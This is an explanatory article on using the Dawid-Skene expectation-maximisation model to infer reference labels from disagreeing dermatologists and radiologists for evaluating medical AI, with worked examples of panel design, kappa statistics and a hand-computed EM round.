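# Inferring a reference standard from disagreeing dermatologists with expectation maximisation

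## Why expert diagnoses are combined when there is no gold standard

Evaluators measure the accuracy of a medical test or an AI system by comparing its answers with labels that count as correct. For many diagnoses, no laboratory result supplies those labels, so evaluators ask doctors, usually several of them, and the doctors disagree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a method that uses the pattern of who agrees with whom to estimate both how often each doctor errs and which label is probably right. Researchers now build labels this way to train and test medical AI systems, including in dermatology, where doctors diagnose largely by eye.

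*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) describes six dermatologists who looked at photographs of one skin lesion and each listed one or more possible diagnoses in order. Two put hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, alone at the top. One listed only melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One could not choose between hemangioma, melanoma and a skin tag. The other two began with pyogenic granuloma and angiokeratoma, which are also benign. Five of the six had melanoma somewhere on their list.

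Two AI models, choosing among 419 conditions, named three candidates each. Both included hemangioma, but only model B included melanoma. Both models are right if the correct answer is the diagnosis most often ranked first, but model A has missed a cancer if it is melanoma. Stutz and colleagues kept the uncertainty in the score, but the result still depended on how they combined the six lists. Model A was right 70% of the time under one statistical model and 52% under another, while model B stayed at 99% or above.

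Dermatologists often disagree about a diagnosis. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) took 78 cases that patients had photographed themselves and that three dermatologists had each diagnosed. They held out one dermatologist at a time and compared that doctor's first choice with the top diagnosis of the other two combined. The held-out dermatologist matched the other two 28.6% of the time, and the best AI model matched them 29.1% of the time. These 78 cases were harder than the rest of the collection, so both figures would probably be higher on ordinary cases. Still, it is hard to interpret an AI system equalling a dermatologist on this measure, because both could be wrong most of the time, or the two dermatologists they were compared with could be.

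### Measuring errors against a standard

A *reference standard* is the set of labels that an evaluator treats as correct, whether or not they contain mistakes. A *gold standard* is a reference standard that is practically free of error. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review of how to evaluate tests without a gold standard, reserves the term for a test with no false positives or false negatives. For many skin cancers the gold standard is a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope.

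Even biopsy is "practically free of error" only by convention, and for melanoma that description slightly overstates its reliability. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which agreement on the histopathology, the microscopic reading, had a mean kappa of about 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, so 0.5 is only moderate.

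Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a dermatologist examines 1,000 lesions and every one of them then goes to biopsy.

| | Biopsy: cancer | Biopsy: no cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist: cancer | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Dermatologist: no cancer | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of cases that truly have the condition, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cancers that the dermatologist calls cancer, here 180 of 200, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless lesions that the dermatologist calls harmless, here 720 of 800, also 90%. Only 180 of the 260 cancer calls are right, about 69%. That proportion would fall in a clinic where cancer is rarer, even if the dermatologist's skill stayed the same. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, therefore prefer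 to describe an observer by sensitivity and specificity.

Without the biopsies, the totals on the right, 260 and 740, are still known, but nobody can tell how either number splits between the two columns. The column a case belongs in is then a *latent class*, a category that nobody observes. Walter and Irwig use the term because the true state is hidden, although a statistical model can still estimate how probable each state is.

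### Tests done, tests skipped and tests that do not exist

"No gold standard" can describe quite different predicaments, and the remedies differ too.

Sometimes a panel of experts isn't needed because every case has a decisive result. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* used only biopsy-verified lesions: 1,981 from HAM10000, a public collection of magnified skin images, and 1,654 that several clinics had gathered for research. But doctors tend to biopsy lesions that worry them, so a system's accuracy on biopsied lesions may not carry over to the ordinary moles that make up much of a clinic's work.

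More often, a decisive test exists but only some patients had it. *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* reports biopsy confirmation for 64% of its images, compared with 58% for PAD-UFES-20, another public collection, and 53% for HAM10000. The treating dermatologist or a group of experts labelled the rest. Biopsies are not missing at random. In *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, every malignant label rests on a pathology report, while most contributors labelled an unbiopsied lesion benign if experts agreed that it was or if it had shown no malignant change for at least six months. A melanoma that all the experts mistake for a mole can therefore remain labelled benign.

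Suppose that, in the invented table, surgeons biopsy all 260 lesions that the dermatologist suspects but only one in ten of the other 740. Those 74 biopsies find, on average, 2 cancers and 72 harmless lesions. An evaluator who counts only biopsied lesions will calculate a sensitivity of 99% (180 of 182) and a specificity of 47% (72 of 152), although both are actually 90%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call this distortion verification bias, and they found 51 statistical methods for studies in which some patients lack the gold standard. Most of these methods use the patients who had the test to correct for the missing results.

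Sometimes no test exists for any patient. Dermatologists often examine skin through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that reveals structures such as branching blood vessels or pigment arranged like the spokes of a wheel. These *dermoscopic patterns* are signs of particular diagnoses, and an AI system that names them can give a reason for its answer. A pathologist can confirm that a lesion is a basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. But Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* that a biopsy cannot establish which dermoscopic patterns were present. Trained people identify these patterns by looking at an image, and no laboratory test can settle a disagreement about them.

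A single set of images can raise both problems. Silva-Clavería and colleagues had biopsies for 91 of their 204 lesions, so they could partly check the cancer diagnosis but not the dermoscopic patterns. Anyone who calculates labels from several experts' opinions can use the available biopsies to check the calculated diagnoses, but can compare the calculated pattern labels only with more opinions.

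### The trouble with trusting the most senior doctor

One shortcut is to treat the best doctor's answers as the truth. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022), a review of software that traces the outlines of lesions, reports that some researchers keep only one annotation, such as the most experienced expert's. Silva-Clavería and colleagues used a much milder version, taking a majority vote among four dermatologists and letting the most experienced break ties.

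Assuming that a senior clinician is always right biases the estimated error rates of everyone else, and the size of this bias is easy to underestimate. Walter and Irwig objected to the assumption because of this bias, though they understood why it is tempting, at least when the clinician is compared with junior students.

Suppose a senior dermatologist, more accurate than the first, labels the same 1,000 lesions, 200 of them cancers. With a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, the senior calls 230 lesions cancer, of which 190 are cancers and 40 are harmless. If the two dermatologists make mistakes independently, the first will agree with the senior's cancer label on 171 of those cancers and 4 of those harmless lesions. Measured against the senior's labels, the first dermatologist's sensitivity is therefore 175 out of 230, or 76%, when it is really 90%. Specificity hardly changes, from 90%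 to 89%. Sensitivity falls more because cancers are the minority here, so the senior's 40 false alarms make up a large share of the 230 lesions labelled cancer.

The same bias affects the measured performance of an AI system. A flawless system would score a sensitivity of 83%, because it would correctly classify the 40 harmless lesions as harmless, while a system that had learned to copy the senior, mistakes included, would score 100%. The bias can also make a colleague who trained under the senior, and who makes the same mistakes, look better than they are.

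An evaluator who knew the senior dermatologist's error rates could correct for them. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found seven methods that correct a new test's results for an imperfect standard of known accuracy. But measuring the senior's accuracy normally requires a gold standard, which the evaluator doesn't have.

For studies with several fallible sources and no such knowledge, the same review describes four approaches. Discrepancy analysis sends only the disputed cases to a further test, but the reviewers note that it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. A composite standard combines several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance. A panel of experts can decide each patient's diagnosis. Latent class analysis treats the true state as hidden and estimates every source's accuracy at once, without taking any one source as the truth. Dawid and Skene's method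 is a form of latent class analysis.

### The anaesthetists' forms

Dawid and Skene started from patient records, where much of the information is subject to error and usually nobody can look up the right answer afterwards. The *data coding models* chapter in the manual for Stan, a statistical programming language, describes the original task as sorting doctors' statements about patient histories into fixed categories. The 1979 paper offered a way to estimate each observer's error rates for questions with several possible answers, "even when the patient's 'true' response is not available".

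Its best-known data concern fitness for surgery. Five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and graded the patient's health before the operation on a four-point scale. The first anaesthetist read the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four read them once. This gave seven grades per patient and 315 in all, which are still available in CRAN's *Package {rater}*, a free software package. No blood test measures fitness for surgery on this scale, so these data resemble the dermoscopic patterns more than the half-biopsied moles.

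The model assumes each patient has one hidden true grade and describes each anaesthetist with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely that anaesthetist is to assign each grade to a patient of each true grade. With four grades, each table has 12 numbers free to vary. The tables for the five anaesthetists have 60 such numbers in total, and the shares of patients in the four grades add three. Fitting the model therefore means estimating 63 unknowns from 315 ratings, without knowing any patient's true grade.

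Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model using a newer method that starts from a weak assumption that raters are right more often than not. They estimated that about 40% of patients were in grade 1, 40% in grade 2, 14% in grade 3 and 8% in grade 4. When a patient's hidden grade was 1, the first anaesthetist gave a 1 about 86% of the time and a 2 about 10% of the time. Most errors by all five anaesthetists were also off by a single grade. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model assigned almost all the probability to one grade. For one of the other five, the probability was 60% for grade 2 and 40% for grade 1.

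This near-certainty may be overstated. The first anaesthetist gave three of each patient's seven grades, and the model treats these as independent evidence, though a doctor who misjudges a form once may well misjudge it again. Pullin and colleagues note that the original calculation went further, setting some probabilities to exactly 0 or 1, as if particular mistakes could never happen.

That calculation used expectation maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden grades from the error rates and estimating the error rates from the hidden grades, until neither changes. Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure", though the slowness matters less on a modern computer. "Sure" refers to reaching the estimates that best fit the ratings under the model, which can still be wrong about the patients.

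The method uses only the experts' labels to estimate the probability of every possible label for each case, each rater's error rates, and prevalence. It can also give careful raters more weight without anyone deciding beforehand who they are. These estimates depend on several assumptions. Each case must have one true class, and a rater's error rates must be the same for every case in that class, however difficult. The raters' mistakes must be independent of one another once the true class is fixed. The raters must also all be judging the same thing, a condition that *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* states for latent class models in general. This condition fails if one dermatologist marks any visible vessel and another marks only the thick branching ones. In *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, Asselineau, Paye and colleagues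 (2018) applied such models to five tests for a gut infection in 623 patients. They called the models a promising alternative to an imperfect standard, but warned that they rest on assumptions of this sort and can suffer when data are sparse. They also described the models as "statistically defining the true disease status", which is accurate because the hidden class is whatever best explains the raters' answers. If most raters mistake the same harmless lesion for a cancer, the model will probably classify it as a cancer too.

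## Choosing the panel and measuring how far its members disagree

The Dawid-Skene model uses only the raters' labels, so the design of the panel limits what anyone can learn from it. A simple count shows that two dermatologists are too few.

### Counting the unknowns

For a yes-or-no label such as "this image shows ulceration", the model has two unknowns for each rater, sensitivity and specificity, plus the prevalence, so R raters give 2R + 1 unknowns. The model estimates them from how often each pattern of answers occurs. Two raters can answer a case in four ways (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), and R raters can answer it in 2^R ways. The shares of cases in these patterns add up to 100%, so only 2^R − 1 of the shares are independent.

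| Raters | Unknowns | Independent facts | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 short |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 6 spare |
| 5 | 11 | 31 | 20 spare |

Being two facts short means that different accuracies can explain the same labels. Suppose two dermatologists label 100 images for the presence of a sign. Both say yes to 34, both say no to 34, and they disagree on 32, with each saying yes to 16 of those. If half the images truly show the sign, these numbers could come from two dermatologists who are each right 80% of the time, or from one who never errs and another who is right 68% of the time. More images won't help, because both explanations predict the same proportions.

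Most of the remedies that Walter and Irwig review for two raters replace the missing facts with assumptions, such as treating one rater's error rates as known. Another option is to have the same two raters label two groups of patients with different prevalences. That gives 6 facts for 6 unknowns if each rater's error rates are the same in both groups.

With three raters, the model has seven parameters and the data supply seven independent counts. The model will therefore fit the data exactly unless that would take an impossible value, such as a sensitivity above 100%, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. In Walter and Irwig's example, three radiologists looked for pleural thickening, a thickening of the lining around the lungs, on the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. All three saw it in 34 men, none saw it in 1,513, and they disagreed about the other 145. The model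 estimates that the prevalence was 5.4% and that the second radiologist missed 36% of true cases, while the other two each missed about a quarter. Data from three raters can't show whether the second radiologist was less accurate, applied different criteria, or only looked worse because the other two made the same mistakes.

A fourth rater provides extra data for testing the model. Walter and Irwig considered three to five raters a reasonable compromise, partly because larger panels required much more computation in 1988. Dermatologists' time probably limits panel size more than computation does now. All these counts are for yes-or-no labels, and allowing many possible diagnoses adds far more unknowns to estimate for each rater.

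### When raters see only some of the cases

Few panels have every member label every case. In SCIN, the public collection that Dolphin and Knowles used, one to three dermatologists from a pool of ten labelled each case. The public release lists all the diagnoses for a case together without marking who gave each one. Dolphin and Knowles had to infer where one doctor's list ended and the next began from jumps in the confidence ratings, which worked for only 78 of 318 cases. Even in those cases, they could group diagnoses by doctor within a case but could not match doctors across cases. The Dawid-Skene model requires each doctor's labels to be linked across cases, so a dataset needs a code for each rater.

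How images are divided among raters also matters. In a large panel where each image goes to only two raters, every pair might produce the table above (34, 16, 16 and 34). Raters who are right 80% of the time would produce it if half the images show the sign, but so would raters with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 70% if 30% of the images do. Recruiting more raters wouldn't separate these explanations if each image still went to only two. Sending each image to three raters would, because all three would say yes to 26% of images in the first case and 28% in the second, but a couple of hundred images would be too few to detect that difference reliably.

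Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, proved that pairs of raters can be enough if, for every class, the panel includes someone who almost never gives that label to a case of another class. Nobody needs to know who that person is, but they advise having every pair of raters share some cases, so that everyone overlaps with the reliable rater for each class. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) calls some of the assumptions behind this pairwise approach "restrictive and somewhat unnatural". A handful of dermatologists may well lack such a rater for some rare signs, so it seems safer to send a good share of the images to at least three of them.

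Cases should be assigned to doctors at random, because otherwise a doctor who happens to receive the hard ones will look careless. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of a disorder of the tube between the ear and the throat, split six experts into two panels and allocated patients to the panels at random, balanced by original diagnosis. It gave 20 patients to both panels to check whether the panels agreed. Clinics, by contrast, often ask for a second opinion only on cases that the first doctor finds suspicious. Walter and Irwig point out that each new reader in such a chain adds two unknowns to estimate but only one new fact to estimate them from.

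### Rare signs need more positive cases

The model estimated the first radiologist's specificity at 98.9%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and sensitivity at 76.5%, with a standard error of 11 points. Sensitivity is much less certain because only about 91 of the 1,692 men had thickened linings, and a radiologist can miss thickening only in those men. If a gold standard had identified them, the standard error for sensitivity would have been about 4 points.

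The problem is worse for some dermoscopic patterns. One dermatologist on the panel of Silva-Clavería and colleagues saw the spoke-wheel pattern in only 12 of 204 images. If exactly 12 images truly show it and a rater recognises nine of them, the rater's estimated sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 91%, even when the truth is known. A thousand more images without the pattern would leave that interval unchanged. Narrowing it to about 10 points either side would take about 72 images with the pattern, or more than 1,200 images in all if the pattern stays equally rare. Searching for lesions likely to show the pattern would reduce the number of images needed, but the prevalence in the sample would no longer match the clinic's. If the search finds mostly textbook examples, the raters' sensitivity will also be overestimated.

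### What the raters see and how they answer

Raters should label the cases alone before they discuss them. A panel that talks until it agrees produces only one label per case, so there are no disagreements to use in estimating each rater's error rates, and a confident member may have swayed the rest. The raters can still reach a consensus afterwards, but the Dawid-Skene model should use their earlier labels. *Influence of Atopic Dermatitis on the Dermoscopic Phenotype*, a study of skin reactions to allergy tests, reports agreement of 84% to 97% on key signs before its raters reached a consensus.

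Whether raters should also get the patient's history depends on the question. A doctor making a diagnosis would normally have it, and Signer, Mokhtari and colleagues (2026), in *Publicly Available Large Language Models for Trichoscopy*, acknowledge that a single image of the scalp leaves out the history and the rest of the examination. But if the question is whether an image shows a particular sign, knowing the history might lead a rater to see what they expect. In *The Tunnel Window Sign Identifies Active Scabies Infestation*, four raters looked for one sign in 212 images. One of them, the principal investigator, had first described the sign and also knew the clinical context. Whenever this rater and another disagreed, the investigator had seen the sign and the other had not. The investigator may have been better at spotting the sign, or may have seen it because they hoped to, and the study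 could not rule out the second explanation.

The panel should not see the answers of the AI system being evaluated, because these could bias the reference standard towards the system. If the same dermatologists' performance is also compared with the AI's, the dermatologists and the AI should have the same information. In *Assessment of high- and low-risk histopathologic subtypes of basal cell carcinoma* (Liang, Shahrouki and colleagues, 2026), nine dermatologists saw a magnified image, an ordinary close-up and the lesion's location, while the main AI model had only the magnified image.

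The panel can give one diagnosis or answer a list of yes-or-no questions. Agreement is harder when the diagnoses are more specific. In *Reliability and Accuracy of Inpatient Teledermatology in Asian Patients*, remote dermatologists agreed with those at the bedside 80% of the time across 19 broad categories, but 67% of the time across 61 specific diagnoses. A list of signs avoids having to choose how specific the diagnoses should be, and leaves few unknowns for each sign. *MultiTask learning AI system to assist BCC diagnosis with dual explanation* (Matas, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) uses seven signs, and counts a lesion as a basal cell carcinoma if it shows at least one of six patterns and doesn't show the seventh, a pigment network. However, doctors may stop looking once they have found an obvious sign of cancer, which Silva-Clavería and colleagues suspect happened with the spoke-wheel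 pattern. Liang and colleagues at least required an answer to every question.

Specialists can be much more accurate than other dermatologists. On the scalp images, hair specialists' first diagnosis was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for other board-certified dermatologists and 49% for residents. But Walter and Irwig warn that clinicians with similar training are likely to make similar errors on the same patients, which is a reason to recruit specialists from different places.

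Having one doctor read every image three times does not replace a panel, even though the model can be fitted to the results. If the doctor's two error rates stay the same, the only other unknown is the share of images that show the sign, and all three can be estimated from the shares of images that get one, two or three yeses. But the model's hidden class will be whatever this doctor usually sees, including any sign the doctor consistently mistakes for another. Repeat readings are useful for checking the doctor's consistency.

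### Kappa and Hamming distance

Researchers usually report how far a panel agrees before they combine its labels. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two raters who say no to nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. *Cohen's kappa*, for two raters, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two vets judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit to breed. Both said yes to 52 dogs and no to one, and they disagreed about seven, so they agreed on 88.3%. One vet had said yes to 58 dogs and the other to 53. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would both have said yes to 85.4% of the dogs and no to 0.4% on average, so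 chance agreement is 85.8%. Kappa is (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or about 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data to make yes and no about equally common, but kept the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

*Fleiss' kappa* uses the same formula for larger panels. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who agree on a case, averaged over all cases. Chance agreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the pooled answers would match. In *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Virtual Histopathology*, a test of a new way to image tissue, pathologists graded three basal cell carcinomas as low- or high-risk, with seven ratings for each. Twenty of the 21 ratings were the same. All the pairs agreed on two specimens and 15 of 21 pairs agreed on the third, so observed agreement is 0.9048. Chance agreement is (20/21)² + (1/21)², or 0.9093. Kappa is (0.9048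 − 0.9093) / (1 − 0.9093), or −0.05, which is nominally worse than chance even though the panel was almost unanimous.

Kappa also falls when a sign is rare, even if the raters' error rates stay the same. Suppose two raters each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of images whatever the prevalence. If half the images show the sign, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If 5% show it, each rater marks it as present in 14% of images, chance agreement rises to 76%, and kappa drops to 0.25. Silva-Clavería and colleagues' Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 for the spoke-wheel pattern is about what such raters would produce at 5% prevalence. Only about a third of each rater's positive labels would then be correct, so the low kappa reflects unreliable labels in that sample, but it is a poor guide to the raters' skill.

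Rarity doesn't explain every low kappa. Liang and colleagues gave their nine dermatologists a written manual defining each sign, but Fleiss' kappa over 249 lesions still ranged from 0.22 for unfocused vessels to 0.68 for ulceration seen without magnification. By the panel's most common answer, unfocused vessels were about as common as pigmented structures (32% and 29% of lesions), but kappa for pigmented structures was 0.64, so the dermatologists must have differed about what counts as an unfocused vessel. A precise definition of a distinctive sign may help, since the four raters of the scabies sign had all read the same description and reached a kappa of 0.87.

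*Hamming distance* compares whole lists of signs. Each dermatologist's seven answers form a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for a sign that is present, and the distance is the number of places where two rows differ. The rows 0100001 and 0110000 differ in the third and seventh places, so their distance is 2. The measure does not correct for chance, and it gives every sign equal weight. Under Matas and colleagues' rule, 0000001 is a basal cell carcinoma and 1000001 is not, though the distance is only 1. The rows 0100000 and 0011111 are 6 apart, but both count as basal cell carcinoma, so dermatologists can agree about the cancer while disagreeing widely about the signs.

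### Agreement is not accuracy

Signer and colleagues also showed the scalp images to four general-purpose AI models, all since superseded. They used AC1, a statistic related to kappa, to measure agreement, and counted two raters as agreeing on a case if both were right or both were wrong. Agreement was 0.70 among the AI models and 0.56 among the hair specialists. But the AI models' first diagnosis was right only 18% of the time, so they agreed mostly because they were wrong about the same cases.

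Experienced dermatologists can also misdiagnose the same images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) picked 190 magnified skin images that five neural networks had all misclassified and 80 that all five had classified correctly. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, diagnosed them without seeing the true labels. Fleiss' kappa among the dermatologists was 0.46 on the images the networks had classified correctly and 0.28 on those they had misclassified. The dermatologists' agreement with the true labels fell much further, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 to 0.08.

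Some of those labels may have been wrong, since the hard images were ones that the networks had classified differently from their labels. But Cino and colleagues could trace the labels of 254 hard images, and 245 of those had been confirmed under the microscope. The panel reached a majority diagnosis on 58 hard images of melanomas, and for 18 of them that diagnosis was a mole.

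## Running the expectation-maximisation algorithm step by step

Kappa measures how much a panel disagrees, but not who was wrong about which image. Dawid and Skene's model is designed to estimate that. With three raters and a yes-or-no question, each round of expectation maximisation (EM) is short enough to work out by hand. Walter and Irwig published all the counts needed for three radiologists who looked for pleural thickening on 1,692 chest X-rays. The arithmetic would be the same for three dermatologists looking for ulceration.

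### The likelihood

To put the model in symbols, write πₖ for the share of cases in class k, θⱼₖ(l) for the entry in rater j's confusion matrix that gives the probability of the label l for a case of class k, and yᵢⱼ for the label that rater j actually gave to case i. The *likelihood* is the probability of all the observed labels:

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ [ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼₖ(yᵢⱼ) ]

The inner product multiplies the raters' label probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent within each class. The sum runs over every class the case might belong to, and the outer product runs over all the cases. The inner product leaves out any rater who skipped the case, according to Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*.

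Call the radiologists readers 1, 2 and 3, with sensitivities s₁, s₂ and s₃ and specificities c₁, c₂ and c₃, and write ρ for the prevalence. The probability that only reader 1 calls a film positive is then

P(yes, no, no) = ρ × s₁ × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) + (1 − ρ) × (1 − c₁) × c₂ × c₃

The first term covers films with thickening that readers 2 and 3 missed. The second covers normal films on which reader 1 raised a false alarm. Fitting the model means finding the seven numbers that make the observed counts most probable.

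If the true answer for each film were known, we could estimate each reader's values by counting. Without true answers, the best value for one reader depends on the values for the other two, and with larger panels there is generally no formula that gives all the values at once. EM therefore fills in the missing answers with probabilities.

### The two steps

In the expectation step, or E-step, the algorithm takes the current estimates as correct and calculates each case's *posterior probability* of belonging to each class. For class k, this is the prevalence of the class times the product of the raters' label probabilities, divided by the same quantity added up over all classes:

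qᵢₖ = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼₖ(yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼₘ(yᵢⱼ)

In the maximisation step, or M-step, the algorithm recalculates the prevalences and confusion matrices as weighted counts. A film with a posterior of 0.9 counts as nine-tenths of a positive film and one-tenth of a negative one:

πₖ = (sum of qᵢₖ over all cases) / (number of cases)

θⱼₖ(l) = (sum of qᵢₖ over the cases that rater j labelled l) / (sum of qᵢₖ over all the cases that rater j labelled)

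Pepe and Janes (2005) show in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* why weighted counts are the right choice. If the true classes were known, the log-likelihood would depend on reader 1's sensitivity s only through A log s + B log(1 − s), where A is the number of positive films that reader 1 caught and B is the number missed. This expression is largest at s = A/(A + B), the ordinary proportion. When the classes are unknown, EM replaces A and B with their expected values, which are sums of posteriors. The same reasoning gives the specificity and the prevalence.

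### One round by hand

These are the published counts, with the results of the first E-step and the final posteriors.

| Readers 1, 2, 3 | Films | First posterior | Films × first posterior | Final posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | 1,513 | 0.0003 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| no, no, yes | 21 | 0.104 | 2.2 | 0.275 |
| no, yes, no | 59 | 0.022 | 1.3 | 0.059 |
| no, yes, yes | 11 | 0.902 | 9.9 | 0.949 |
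| yes, no, no | 23 | 0.105 | 2.4 | 0.274 |
| yes, no, yes | 19 | 0.979 | 18.6 | 0.991 |
| yes, yes, no | 12 | 0.903 | 10.8 | 0.949 |
| yes, yes, yes | 34 | 0.9997 | 34.0 | 0.9998 |

The algorithm needs initial estimates, and Walter and Irwig took theirs from the majority vote. At least two readers called 76 films positive, so the starting prevalence is 76/1,692, or 4.5%. Reader 1 called 65 of those 76 films positive, which gives a starting sensitivity of 85.5%. Reader 1 also called 23 of the other 1,616 films positive, so the starting specificity is 98.6%. The same calculation gives reader 2 a sensitivity of 75.0% and a specificity of 96.3%, and reader 3 a sensitivity of 84.2% and a specificity of 98.7%.

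Now take a film that only reader 1 called positive. If the film shows thickening, reader 1 was right and the other two missed it:

0.045 × 0.855 × 0.250 × 0.158 = 0.0015

If the film is normal, reader 1 was wrong and the other two were right:

0.955 × 0.0142 × 0.963 × 0.987 = 0.0129

The posterior is 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.0129), or about 0.105 using unrounded values. The majority vote had counted these 23 films as certainly normal. The E-step gives each about one chance in ten of showing thickening, so together they count as 2.4 positive films.

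The M-step adds up the fourth column. The total is 79.7 before rounding, so the new prevalence is 79.7/1,692, or 4.7%. The four rows in which reader 1 said yes contribute 65.8, so reader 1's new sensitivity is 65.8/79.7, or 82.6%. Reader 1 made 88 positive calls, so the other 22.2 count as false alarms among 1,612.3 normal films, and the specificity stays at 98.6%. The next round's E-step starts from these new values.

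| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Reader 1's sensitivity | 85.5% | 82.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 76.5% |
| Posterior if only reader 1 says yes | 0.105 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.199 | 0.274 |

When the algorithm finishes, any film with two positive calls has a posterior of about 0.95 or more, and no film with a single positive call has one above 0.28. Converting these posteriors to yes-or-no labels with a cut-off of 0.5 would therefore give every film the same label as the majority vote.

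The accuracy estimates have changed, though. Reader 1's estimated miss rate rose from 14.5% to 23.5%. The majority vote overstates readers' sensitivity because each reader's own vote helps decide the "truth", and because a film that two of the three readers missed can never count as positive. Under the fitted model, the expected number of truly positive films is about 16 among the 103 with a single positive call, and about two among the 1,513 that nobody called positive. The model can't identify which films these are, but if its assumptions hold, it gives a much better estimate than the majority vote of how many cases a typical reader misses.

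### When to stop

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, note that every round increases the likelihood. But the algorithm can be slow. In the X-ray example, each of the first three rounds closes a little under a quarter of the remaining gap to the final prevalence. Walter and Irwig reported satisfactory convergence after three iterations. EM wouldn't converge that quickly from the same start, so they probably used a faster routine to maximise the same likelihood.

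Researchers use different stopping rules. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) stops when the likelihood changes by less than 0.000001 between rounds. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), which proposes a quicker version of the algorithm, stops when the class shares change by less than 0.0001. It leaves the raters' error rates out of the rule because fluctuations in those rates could end the run too early.

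*Fast Dawid-Skene* also suggests ideally stopping when the labels stop changing. That may be fine for someone who only wants labels, but it's a poor rule for estimating accuracy. The labels in the X-ray example never change, so this rule would stop the algorithm after the first round and give reader 1's sensitivity as 82.6%, six percentage points too high.

The remaining gap can also be larger than the change in the last round. If each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap, a change of 0.0001 means that about 0.0003 is left. This hardly matters for a prevalence of 5%, but it would for a sign that appears in one image in a thousand. A stricter limit adds almost no computing time on a modern computer.

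### Where to start

If the algorithm starts by giving every film a 50% chance of being positive, its estimates of the films never change. Reader 1 called 5.2% of all films positive, so the M-step estimates that reader 1 called 5.2% of the positive films and 5.2% of the negative films positive. Every other reader also gets the same rate for both groups. With these estimates, no reader's labels help distinguish positive films from negative ones, so the next E-step returns 50% for every film. Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, identify this start as a saddle point, where the likelihood is flat but not at a peak.

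Starting from the majority vote avoids the problem. An even number of raters can tie, and *Fast Dawid-Skene* breaks ties at random. An evaluator could also start from the share of raters who said yes, so a two-two split starts at 0.5 and other cases start higher or lower.

The likelihood can have several peaks, and EM climbs the one uphill from its starting point. The output doesn't show whether a higher peak exists. The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starting points as well as from the majority vote, and keep the run with the highest likelihood. Zhang and colleagues instead developed a better starting point. They divided the raters into three groups, calculated approximate confusion matrices from the agreement between groups, and started EM from these matrices. They proved that, with enough raters and cases and under some conditions on the raters' accuracy, one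 round of EM from this start labels every case correctly with high probability.

Zhang and colleagues' starting point made little difference in practice. They compared it with the majority vote on five collections of labels from crowd workers, which included bird species, dog breeds and the relevance of search results. After EM, the error rates from the two starting points differed by about one percentage point on the bird labels and by less than a quarter of a point on the other four collections.

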